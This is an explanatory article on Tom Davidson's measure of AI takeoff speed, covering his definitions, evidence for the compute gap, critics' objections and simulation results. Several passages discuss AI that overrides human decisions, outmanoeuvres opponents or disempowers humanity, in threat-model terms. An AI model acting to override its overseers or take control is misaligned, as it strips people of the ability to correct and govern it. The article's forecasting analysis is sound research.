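# Tom Davidson's measure of AI takeoff speed: the time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks

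## What the measure says and why Davidson chose it

In discussions of the future of AI, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. Writers have disagreed about where the period begins and ends, and the research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

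Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) defines takeoff speed as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Fewer years means a faster takeoff. His model's median was about three years. Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving), released a draft in January 2023 and the report itself on 27 June 2023. In a forum post on the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls the two milestones 20%-AI and 100%-AI.

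Davidson cares about the length of takeoff because a short one leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which it is too late to respond. It also leaves less time for safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous, and he expects that research to be unusually valuable. Finally, progress has less time to spread around the world, which raises the chance that a single company or state gains a decisive lead.

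### The clauses of the definition

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a person's work that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. In his example of a plumber, looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what the hands should do from second to second are all cognitive tasks, but turning the wrench is not. Davidson counts tasks at the level of the smallest subtasks, so that he never has to score an AI for partly completing one. Proofreading a document, for example, consists of many subtasks.

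The 20% refers to cognitive tasks, not jobs. Each job involves many tasks, so AI could reach 20% by taking over some of the tasks in almost every occupation without being able to do any whole job. Davidson quotes a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but few consist entirely of them.

Davidson counts AI as "readily" able to do a task if two conditions hold. Using AI for the task must be profitable after counting the costs of engineering and reorganising the work, and organisations must be able to make those changes within one year if they prioritise them. If an insurer had to spend four years rebuilding its records and procedures before an AI could handle claims, the AI could not readily do that task. The definition excludes tasks that AI can do only in demonstrations, and it applies the same one-year limit at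 both the 20% and 100% thresholds.

Davidson then distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI can perform a task if it is capable enough, but automating the task also requires enough computer chips to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. The full version of his study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, uses email as an example. If people worldwide write a billion emails a day, AI automates email-writing only when it can write more than a billion similarly useful emails a day. An AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks automates almost nothing if there are only enough chips to run one copy of it. The same distinction separates 100%-AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI could exist for some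 time before there were enough copies of it to amount to 100%-AI.

Davidson mostly sets aside the cost of running each copy of an AI, based on a rough calculation. When he wrote, a chip that rented for $1 an hour did about 10^14 calculations a second. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so a brain's worth of computation cost about $10 an hour, and he expected the price to fall. He cautions that heavy demand could push chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run.

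Last comes the weighting. A bare count of tasks would treat writing a limerick and diagnosing a tumour as equals, so Davidson weights each task by what people earn while doing it:

weight of a task = pay that all people earn while doing the task ÷ all pay that people earn

Each person's contribution to the top line is their time on the task multiplied by their hourly pay. For example, an economy might have four tasks, all of them cognitive.

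| Task | Hours a week | Hourly pay | Pay earned | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customer emails | 400 | $20 | $8,000 | 20% |
| Writing software | 100 | $80 | $8,000 | 20% |
| Diagnosing plumbing faults | 300 | $40 | $12,000 | 30% |
| Negotiating contracts | 120 | $100 | $12,000 | 30% |

An AI that could readily automate only the emails would be a 20%-AI here, even though emails take up 43% of working hours. An AI that could automate only the software, which takes up 11% of the hours, would also be a 20%-AI. The percentage does not distinguish between these two systems, though they might have very little in common.

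The weights stay frozen at their 2020 values. This makes sense because once machines do a task cheaply, the share of income that goes to it tends to shrink (economists call this a Baumol effect). With current weights, the tasks AI had already mastered would count for less and less. The drawback is that the measure leaves out any new kinds of work people take up after 2020. Davidson lists this among the measure's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of finding out the percentage at any given moment. His texts differ slightly on the base year. The body of the forum post weights tasks by their value in 2022, but the correct year is 2020, which appears in a late footnote to the same post and in the report itself.

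### Why the count starts at 20%

Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary" but argues against starting much lower or higher. One or two isolated successes could be enough to reach 5%. Self-driving vehicles alone might do it, and they would show little about AI in general. By 50%, AI might already be having close to a transformative effect, so the measure would miss much of the interesting period. These arguments don't favour 20% over 15% or 30%, and either of those would give a different number of years for the same course of events.

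World GDP is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers. A fifth of that $50 trillion is $10 trillion, so 20%-AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson notes that this estimate is too high in one way, because many tasks include some physical labour that software cannot take over, and too low in another, because AI is cheaper to run and would probably produce more output than the people it replaced. By the same arithmetic, 1% of cognitive tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. When he wrote, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so he concluded that the AI of the day could not readily automate even 1%.

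He hesitated less over the end point. He thinks AI that could replace all human cognitive work could very likely also disempower humanity permanently if it were inclined to. The interval therefore runs from AI of great economic importance to AI that could take control, although AI could probably take control somewhat before the 100% mark. In the forum post, he expects AI to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it has that power.

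### What AI could do and what it does

AI counts as 20%-AI once it could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, even if it has not replaced anyone and most offices run much as before. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", the growth of AI's abilities, from "impact takeoff", the growth of its actual effects. His measure tracks capabilities takeoff.

Davidson expects the step from 20%-AI to 100%-AI to take about three years. He guesses that actual deployment will take about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, assuming the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. New technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, as computers and the internet did. He also expects workers and organisations facing replacement to try to block the change, and people to hesitate to hand over important decisions even to systems with a good record.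 He holds this view weakly, because companies might keep their best systems for internal research and then release something superhuman all at once, and a superhuman system might be good at persuading regulators to allow its use. He expects AI to be used soon after it is capable enough in AI research itself, where regulations and wary customers matter less.

If the AI is not aligned, Davidson expects the order to reverse. Human decisions would limit AI's effects until the systems could override those decisions, and then the effects would arrive suddenly.

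Davidson based his main measure on capability takeoff because he trusts capability forecasts more, though he thinks impact takeoff is probably more important. To predict impact, he would first have to predict capabilities and then add assumptions about regulation, shortages of physical equipment and the work of fitting AI into existing organisations. Those assumptions would also differ by field, since a lack of factories might slow technological progress but do little to reduce a military advantage. Readers can instead use a capability forecast to make a separate judgement for each field. Davidson acknowledges that capability measures are harder to track and risk being concepts made up for a growth model, with no firm basis in reality.

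### The measures he set aside

The obvious alternative is to measure economic growth. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson considers the time it takes for annual GDP growth to rise from 5% to 20% (5% to 30% in the published summary). Statisticians already collect GDP figures, and GDP tends to rise with military power and technological progress. Growth of 5% would also stand out, since world growth has recently been about 3% and last exceeded 5% in 2006. But these end points are no less arbitrary than those of his own measure, and growth can stall for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. Building a house, for example, takes bricks and land however much thinking goes into it. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour without more equipment or better technology raises GDP only about fourfold (about sixfold in the summary's version).

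Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a different test based on output, in which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Davidson generalises this into a ratio between successive doubling times. If the economy took 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The four doublings that ended between 1500 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every doubling since has had a ratio below 2. The ratios depend less on arbitrary thresholds than a count of years does, but Davidson finds them abstract and hard to reason about.

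Christiano's test has another fault, which the forum post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes. The part of the economy that AI drives can grow smoothly for years while remaining too small to notice. As an invented example, suppose AI's output is $0.2 trillion of a $100 trillion economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output then rises by about 5% in the first year, 20% in the second and 146% in the third. If the same rates held beforehand, output at the start of the third year is only about a third higher than four years earlier. Output therefore doubles within one year without first doubling over four years, so the test classifies the takeoff as fast, although AI's own growth rate never changed.

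Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects to all GDP-based measures. He argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that this could come years before growth picks up. Advances in AI would cause both faster growth and loss of control, but the two might result from different advances and follow them after different delays. AI has to be cheaper than human workers across many trades to speed up the world economy, whereas one very clever system might be enough to steer a political faction even if it cost a million dollars a day. As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, yet world output was still roughly on its old trend and did not really accelerate until about 1850. Kokotajlo does not consider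 the argument conclusive, and he allows that growth might speed up first.

Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by conditions leading up to the point of no return: whether small failures give warning, how varied the leading systems are, how worried people have become, how many groups are at the frontier and how strange the world already looks. He concedes that this gives no precise criteria. Davidson cites the critique with approval, and his measure partly addresses it, since delays in deployment no longer distort the count. But in one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a human-level AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought and still outmanoeuvres its opponents. At that price hardly any task would be profitable to automate, so the world could pass the point of no return well before it reached 100%-AI.

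The best-known older definition is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines takeoff as the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to a reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom calls takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. His interval covers the stage at which AI does most of the work of improving itself. Davidson guesses that this stage would last less than a year, but he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long the world will first have AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential. Bostrom's interval starts roughly where Davidson's ends, so a takeoff that is fast by one definition may be slow by the other.

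Davidson also considers a multiplier on cognitive output. It measures everything that people and AI together achieve in research, strategy and other thinking work by how many remote human workers would have been needed to achieve the same without any AI developed after 2020. Takeoff would then be the time AI takes to raise this total from two to ten times the human-only level. He likes that the multiplier doesn't require dividing credit between people and AI, since there is no sensible way to do so while they depend on each other. It also avoids giving special status to AGI. But nobody can observe the human-only level, because it is a counterfactual.

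### Distance divided by speed

To turn the definition into a forecast, Davidson treats takeoff as a journey: the time it takes is the distance divided by the average speed. He measures both in effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI with the efficiency of the algorithms. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If algorithms improve so that one operation achieves what ten would have achieved in 2020, then each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run at any time,

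effective compute = money spent on computation × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020

The distance, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, is the effective compute needed to train AGI divided by the amount needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He states this ratio in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a gap of four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000.

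Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives an illustrative example in which the weaker AI needs 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms and AGI needs 10^36, a gap of six orders of magnitude. Spending grows at 30% a year, and operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at 40%, for a total of 110%. Since Davidson's rates compound continuously, effective compute roughly triples each year, which is a little under half an order of magnitude. At that rate, crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

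The scheme makes the strong assumption that some amount of computation, possibly vast, would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020, and that later improvements in algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Davidson takes this assumption from Ajeya Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" framework for forecasting when AGI will arrive. The simple division also tracks the tasks AI can perform, whereas the headline measure concerns those it can automate. To connect the two, Davidson assumes that there will be enough chips to run the necessary copies of the AI. He says this assumption fails if AGI takes little computation to train. His full simulation counts the chips instead. Both versions need a figure for the gap, which he ranks second, after the computation needed for AGI, among the inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

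## How much harder 100% is than 20%: evidence from machine learning and biology

Davidson explains the effective FLOP gap with a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI's abilities are water rising over it. Arithmetic is on low ground that flooded long ago, while science and art are high up. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land is the 2020 economic value of a task, and its height is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can readily do it. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering 20% of the land to covering all of it.

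The gap depends only on how much computation it takes to automate 20% of cognitive tasks and how much it takes to automate all of them. A single task that is unusually hard to automate could therefore widen the gap by itself. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 20% automation takes 10^32 operations and full automation takes 10^36, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. Nobody had measured the gap directly, so he estimated it from several kinds of indirect evidence.

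### A ceiling on the gap

If the largest training run so far fell short of 20% automation, the gap can't be larger than the difference between that run's compute and the compute needed for AGI. Davidson's median for AGI is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He took 10^35 from Cotra's biological anchors work, which forecasts AI that transforms the economy, and multiplied it by ten because he thinks AGI is harder. The largest run when he wrote used about 3 × 10^24 operations. The difference is between 11 and 12 orders of magnitude, and the *Takeoff speeds report* gives it as 12. The online summary gives 7.5 for the same two figures, which is an arithmetic error.

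Davidson then lowers the ceiling, based on his judgement that even a system trained with 300 times more compute, about 10^27 operations, could not readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. This puts the gap under about nine orders of magnitude. The ceiling depends heavily on how much compute AGI needs, and so does his best guess for the gap, which falls to two or three orders of magnitude if AGI needs only 10^30 operations and rises to five or six if it needs 10^38 or more.

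### How AI improves with more training

OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with about 300 times (2.5 orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as GPT-2. After using both, Davidson had the impression that two improvements of that size would take AI from readily doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. That implies about five orders of magnitude more effective compute, which he trims to four because newer training methods get more out of each operation. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. This weakens Davidson's estimate because, although the compute behind the two improvements can be counted, his guess that two would be enough rests on impression.

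Language benchmarks show differences between tasks more directly. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models, and on his curves the first benchmark passed 90% four to five orders of magnitude before the last. Davidson cuts this to three, partly to account for better training methods and partly because one of the tests closely resembled what the models were trained to do. He then adds two, for a total of about five, because benchmark designers pick tests of suitable difficulty for current models, whereas paid work varies far more in difficulty.

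Some kinds of training also take more computation than others. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took roughly 10,000 times as much computation to train. If some jobs need training like AlphaStar's while others need only a language model, this difference alone could make the computation gap between 20% and 100% automation more than four orders of magnitude.

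Davidson also looks at how much more training compute AI needs to cross the human range in a single game. In Go, about 2,800 points on the Elo rating scale separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points, so crossing the range takes four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude more compute. He estimates 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude for the narrower range in which people can earn a living from the game.

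### Brains

The biological comparisons give smaller numbers. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concludes that a 10% larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 successive 10% increases, so it would add about 110 points, enough to raise an IQ of 45 to 155. He assumes that this range runs from being able to do under 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times more training compute, because it does more work on each piece of data and also needs more data, so the gap is two orders of magnitude. But people with larger brains don't have longer childhoods in which to learn. If only the compute per year of learning grows, the gap is one order of magnitude.

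Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a similar estimate. Human brains are about three times larger, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap from 20% to 100%, the gap is one to two orders of magnitude. He also makes the comparison with rats, guessing that rats bred for the purpose might manage 20% of cognitive tasks, and gets four to six orders of magnitude, but he finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

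AI exam results suggest slower improvement with scale. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams where the spread of human scores is known, and finds that scores improved by roughly one standard deviation per order of magnitude of effective compute. The same post derives two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude from brain size. Davidson's 110 IQ points are a little over seven standard deviations, so at the exam rate they would take about six or seven orders of magnitude instead of his two. The conversion is rough, but it shows how much the small estimates depend on AI improving with scale as brains do.

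### Training horizons and partial automation

In Cotra's framework, the horizon length is how much data a model must process in training before it's clear whether a small change made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, whereas learning to run a long project might take a month of simulated work for each lesson. A one-month horizon is about five orders of magnitude longer than a ten-second one. If short-horizon training is enough for 20% of tasks but AGI needs long horizons, the gap between 20% and 100% automation is more than five orders of magnitude. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he doubts how useful the concept is, but he would give it more if AGI needed very large amounts of compute.

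Jobs are hard to automate partially, which pushes the estimate down. An AI may be able to write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan, but somebody has to produce that plan. Davidson imagines an economy with 100 basic tasks in which every job uses 90 of them, and firms can't partly automate a job until AI can do 80 of its 90. If AI masters the basic tasks in random order, nearly all jobs remain completely unautomated until it has mastered close to 89 of the 100. Significant automation then starts only shortly before full automation. The one-year limit in his definition of "readily" strengthens the effect.

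In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson rates each kind of evidence from 1 to 5 by how much weight he gives it. He raises the brain figures somewhat because they don't reflect AI being much better at some tasks than at others.

| Evidence | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | sets a ceiling | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | lowers the ceiling | 3 |
| Differences between domains | about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
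| Improvement within a domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | about 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
| Human brain size and IQ | about 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Training horizons | over 5 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | smaller | 4 |

### Objections to the estimate

A reviewer of Davidson's work argues in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that some of this evidence doesn't measure the gap between 20% and 100% automation. That gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. AI had already passed the best humans at Go when it could barely begin on other work, so the time it spent within the human range at Go is weak evidence of how much tasks differ in difficulty. The Go figure could be too large, because most of the range covers amateurs whom nobody would pay to play, or far too small, because it leaves out every other task.

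The reviewer accepts the brain evidence only as a lower bound. In the reviewer's view, tasks vary both in the IQ a person needs for them and in how hard they are for machines relative to people. Comparisons of brain size measure only the first kind of variation, but AI has to cover both. The chimpanzee comparison has the same weakness. Primates share a similar mental architecture, so a growing primate brain would overtake humans at nearly everything within a factor of about two in size. AI is built differently and will probably be useful in many fields long before it leads in all of them. The reviewer doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because an AI that was far ahead in enough fields might make up for its weaknesses, much as people outcompete cheetahs despite being slower.

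The reviewer therefore thinks Davidson should take the largest of his lower bounds instead of averaging them. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows that it is at least five, then it is at least five. This reasoning is right for bounds that are certain, but Davidson's are rough guesses, and the largest of several rough guesses is likely to be too high. The reviewer also measures from the easiest useful task to the hardest, while Davidson starts with 20% of tasks already automated, so part of the spread between tasks lies below his starting point. Even so, the objection shows that the brain evidence shouldn't lower the estimate as much as it does.

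The reviewer also disputes using a smaller gap to stand in for deployment delays. Both shorten takeoff, but events unfold differently under each. Technological growth can become explosive only if the lag between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, and a model with a small gap and no lag doesn't show whether that happens. The reviewer would model the delays explicitly.

Davidson argues both sides. He supports a small gap by arguing that brain size and IQ are the only evidence on how ability grows within the human range, and that partial automation is so hard that it would come only a little before full automation. He supports a large gap by arguing that a 300-fold increase in training compute doesn't improve performance very much, and that short-horizon training may earn trillions of dollars without ever being enough to automate every task. He adds that a modest compute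 requirement for AGI implies a small gap, but a reader convinced that tasks differ greatly could instead conclude that AGI needs more compute than he assumed. AI also took decades to cross the human range in chess, Go and draughts, although the range of players who earn money from these games is much narrower.

### How uneven AI has turned out to be

Researchers now often call AI's abilities "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the pattern as high competence on some tasks and high error on others. Findings from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour a gap in the upper half of Davidson's range for cognitive work as a whole, but a narrower gap within text work.

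METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares fields by "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, which put that field about two years behind. Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows by about 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, so a two-year lag corresponds to roughly 2.4 orders of magnitude. Both kinds of work happen at a desk, so this comparison covers only part of the range of tasks. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with every two to six months in software and reasoning tasks.

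METR warns that these benchmarks leave out most of the skills in nursing and management, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026, METR still expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. These horizons measure working time, which does not convert directly into compute. Performance also varies widely in physical settings, where robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Davidson's measure counts those failures only to the extent that they are cognitive.

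*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a narrower gap. Experienced workers judged AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based job task and accepted 60% of it without edits. Acceptance ranged only from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, and was just 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. But the sample omits many of the tasks that are hardest to automate, because it excludes purely physical work and any task where GPT-4 predicted a time saving of less than 10%.

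Although success rates are fairly similar across fields, the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation may not be very small. The best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% in the 15 months to the third quarter of 2025. At Redwood Research's rate, effective compute grew by about 1.5 orders of magnitude in that time. The 19-point difference between legal work and repair would then correspond to nearly three orders of magnitude, without counting differences between tasks in the same field.

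### Longer reasoning at run time

Davidson defines the gap in terms of training compute, but an AI can also do better by working longer on each problem. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. In 2023 Davidson guessed that longer thinking could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, but he left this out of his estimate of four orders of magnitude. The reviewer thought the trade-off between training and thinking time was too important to omit, and warned that "chain of thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps, was a qualitative advance that a simple multiplier on efficiency wouldn't capture.

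The issue became practical with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much training compute (one order of magnitude) to match the early reasoning models on three tests of science and mathematics. If reasoning helps most with the hardest tasks, it reduces the training compute they require and narrows the gap between 20% and 100% automation. But these tests cover fields where AI was already strong, and gains there do little for the tasks where it lags. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) also lists earlier findings in which more reasoning steps made answers less accurate.

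Some of the measured unevenness between fields may come from how evaluators run the tests. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr argues that many benchmarks give AI much less working time and computation than recent models could use. Larger budgets might therefore reduce the unevenness, which would again mean a narrower gap between 20% and 100% automation.

Reasoning models also make it harder to separate distance from speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models' yearly gain on its capabilities index rose from about 8 points to about 15 after April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. A forecaster can treat that improvement as faster growth in effective compute or as a reduction in the training that AGI requires, but counting it as both would make takeoff look too short.

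## What the economic simulation found

With the gap estimated at four orders of magnitude, the length of takeoff depends on how fast the largest training run grows. Davidson estimates that growth with the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the world economy in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that the group coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website where readers can enter their own values.

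### How the loop works

At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute of the largest training run and the number of chips available, which together determine how many tasks AI can automate. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model is built around three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Automation raises output in all three. Higher economic output pays for larger training runs, and faster research makes computation cheaper and algorithms better, so AI can do more tasks at the next step.

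Human investment also grows, and its growth speeds up at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when companies and governments recognise what AI could be worth. He guesses this happens once AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Investment in hardware research then grows by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour going into software research by 25% instead of 20%. Spending on the largest training run roughly triples each year at first, because developers can devote a larger share of the world's chips to it. Once that share reaches a cap, spending can grow only as more chips are made, and it doubles about every three years. To estimate these rates, he looked at semiconductor revenues, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime.

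To see how automation speeds things up, suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the human work on each remaining task. If AI only keeps pace with them, output doubles. Developers can also run far more copies of the AI than there were workers, but the tasks that people still do limit how much this helps. Growth economists represent such limits with a formula of this kind:

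output = [x·a^ρ + (1 − x)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that AI has automated, a is the AI work on each of those tasks, h is the human work on each remaining task, and ρ sets how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Output and work per task both start at 1. Once people have moved to the remaining tasks, h is 1/(1 − x). If a equals h, output is also 1/(1 − x). If AI work is unlimited and ρ is negative, the first term vanishes and output is (1 − x)^(1/ρ) × 1/(1 − x). At Davidson's best guess of ρ = −0.5, output is 1/(1 − x)^3.

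| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps pace | Output with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The same arithmetic applies to research, so most of the acceleration comes late. The full model lowers these limits by reserving some tasks for equipment. With no new equipment, even unlimited AGI would speed up hardware research only about a hundredfold, a figure Davidson calls a wild guess. Software research is limited by the chips needed for experiments. He also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than other work, so when AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already do 40% of those in AI research.

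### From eight years to three

Davidson starts with a simple calculation that leaves out AI's own contribution. Developers cross one of the gap's four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips for the largest training run. The other three come from making more chips, cheaper computation and better algorithms, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Takeoff therefore lasts about eight years. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take only two to three years, because the larger share of chips would cover half of it.

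Modelling human investment in more detail, including bottlenecks left out of the simple calculation, lengthens the estimated takeoff to about 12 years. Adding AI automation to the model then shortens the estimate to about five years.

The final reduction comes from varying the inputs. Epoch ran the simulation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges, redrawing any combination that implied AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This rules out many cases in which AGI is easy to train but the gap is wide. The median gap falls to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff to about four years. Allowing for the chance that AI research is much easier to automate than other work lowers the median takeoff to about three years. Part of the drop from five years to three therefore depends on Davidson's judgement that AI at the time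 could readily automate very little.

The table gives takeoff lengths in years.

| Percentile | Main run | Lower training requirements | Main run, AI research tasks only | Davidson's own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 20 |

The simulated figures cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100. At least a tenth of the main runs don't. Those runs probably have slow takeoffs, so including them would lengthen the upper tail of takeoff times.

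In the second column, the median compute needed for AGI is about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. This lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap. It also means takeoff begins while the largest training run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so developers can cross much of the gap just by raising that share.

The third column gives the time from 20% to 100% automation of tasks in hardware and software research. This period is longer than the economy-wide one because it starts earlier. In many runs, AI already does most AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy, so progress is already fast when the economy-wide period begins.

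*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, but does not specify which set of random runs produced these figures. They match neither the main set, whose median date is 2043, nor the set with lower training requirements, whose median is 2033.

The last column shows Davidson's estimates after he adjusts for what the model leaves out. He adds about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI's abilities might jump suddenly. Otherwise he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulation, because collecting data, adopting AI in research and reassigning people all take time. He doesn't account for an unusually large effort to slow down out of caution, and he describes his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

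Because the 20% starting point is arbitrary, Davidson also reports doubling times as full automation approaches. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time is 2.9 years for the efficiency of algorithms and 21 years for world output. These fall to 1.2 and 2.4 years two years before full automation, and to 0.2 and 0.7 years one year before. Davidson thinks output grows too fast in the model, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it.

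### Why a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner

If the compute needed for AGI stays at 10^36 operations, widening the gap between 20% automation and AGI from four orders of magnitude to six lowers the 20% threshold from 10^32 to 10^30. Takeoff then spans a larger increase in compute, but it begins earlier. AGI arrives sooner in the simulation because AI helps with research over more of that increase, whereas with a narrow gap it contributes little until AGI is close. Davidson presents it as a general trade-off that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI.

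A critic who examined the model's code found a questionable assumption behind this result. The code divides the gap between 20% automation and AGI into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. It places 50% automation four steps below AGI, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, and 5% nine and a half. Widening the gap makes every step larger, so it also pushes the 5% and 10% thresholds further below the 20% threshold.

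Suppose new evidence shows that the hardest tasks need far more training than expected, so that AGI takes 10^39 operations instead of 10^36. 20% automation still takes 10^32, so the gap grows from four orders of magnitude to seven, and each step grows from about 0.57 to one.

| Share of tasks | Original threshold | New threshold in Davidson's code | New threshold in the critic's version |
|---|---|---|---|
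| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |

Making AGI harder, with no other change, lowers the 5% threshold by more than a factor of ten, so wake-up comes about 2.5 years earlier. The critic instead sets the thresholds below 20% as fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, and the 50% threshold as a weighted average of the 20% and 100% thresholds. Making AGI harder then doesn't change when wake-up happens, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

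Davidson replied that if tasks above the 20% mark are bunched together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too, a connection the critic's version leaves out. Davidson's point is fair, but it doesn't justify the particular steps in the code. He expected the range from about 1% to 20% automation to be at least roughly as wide as the range from 20% to 100%, but in his best-guess scenario the code puts the whole range below 20% within two orders of magnitude and the range above it within four.

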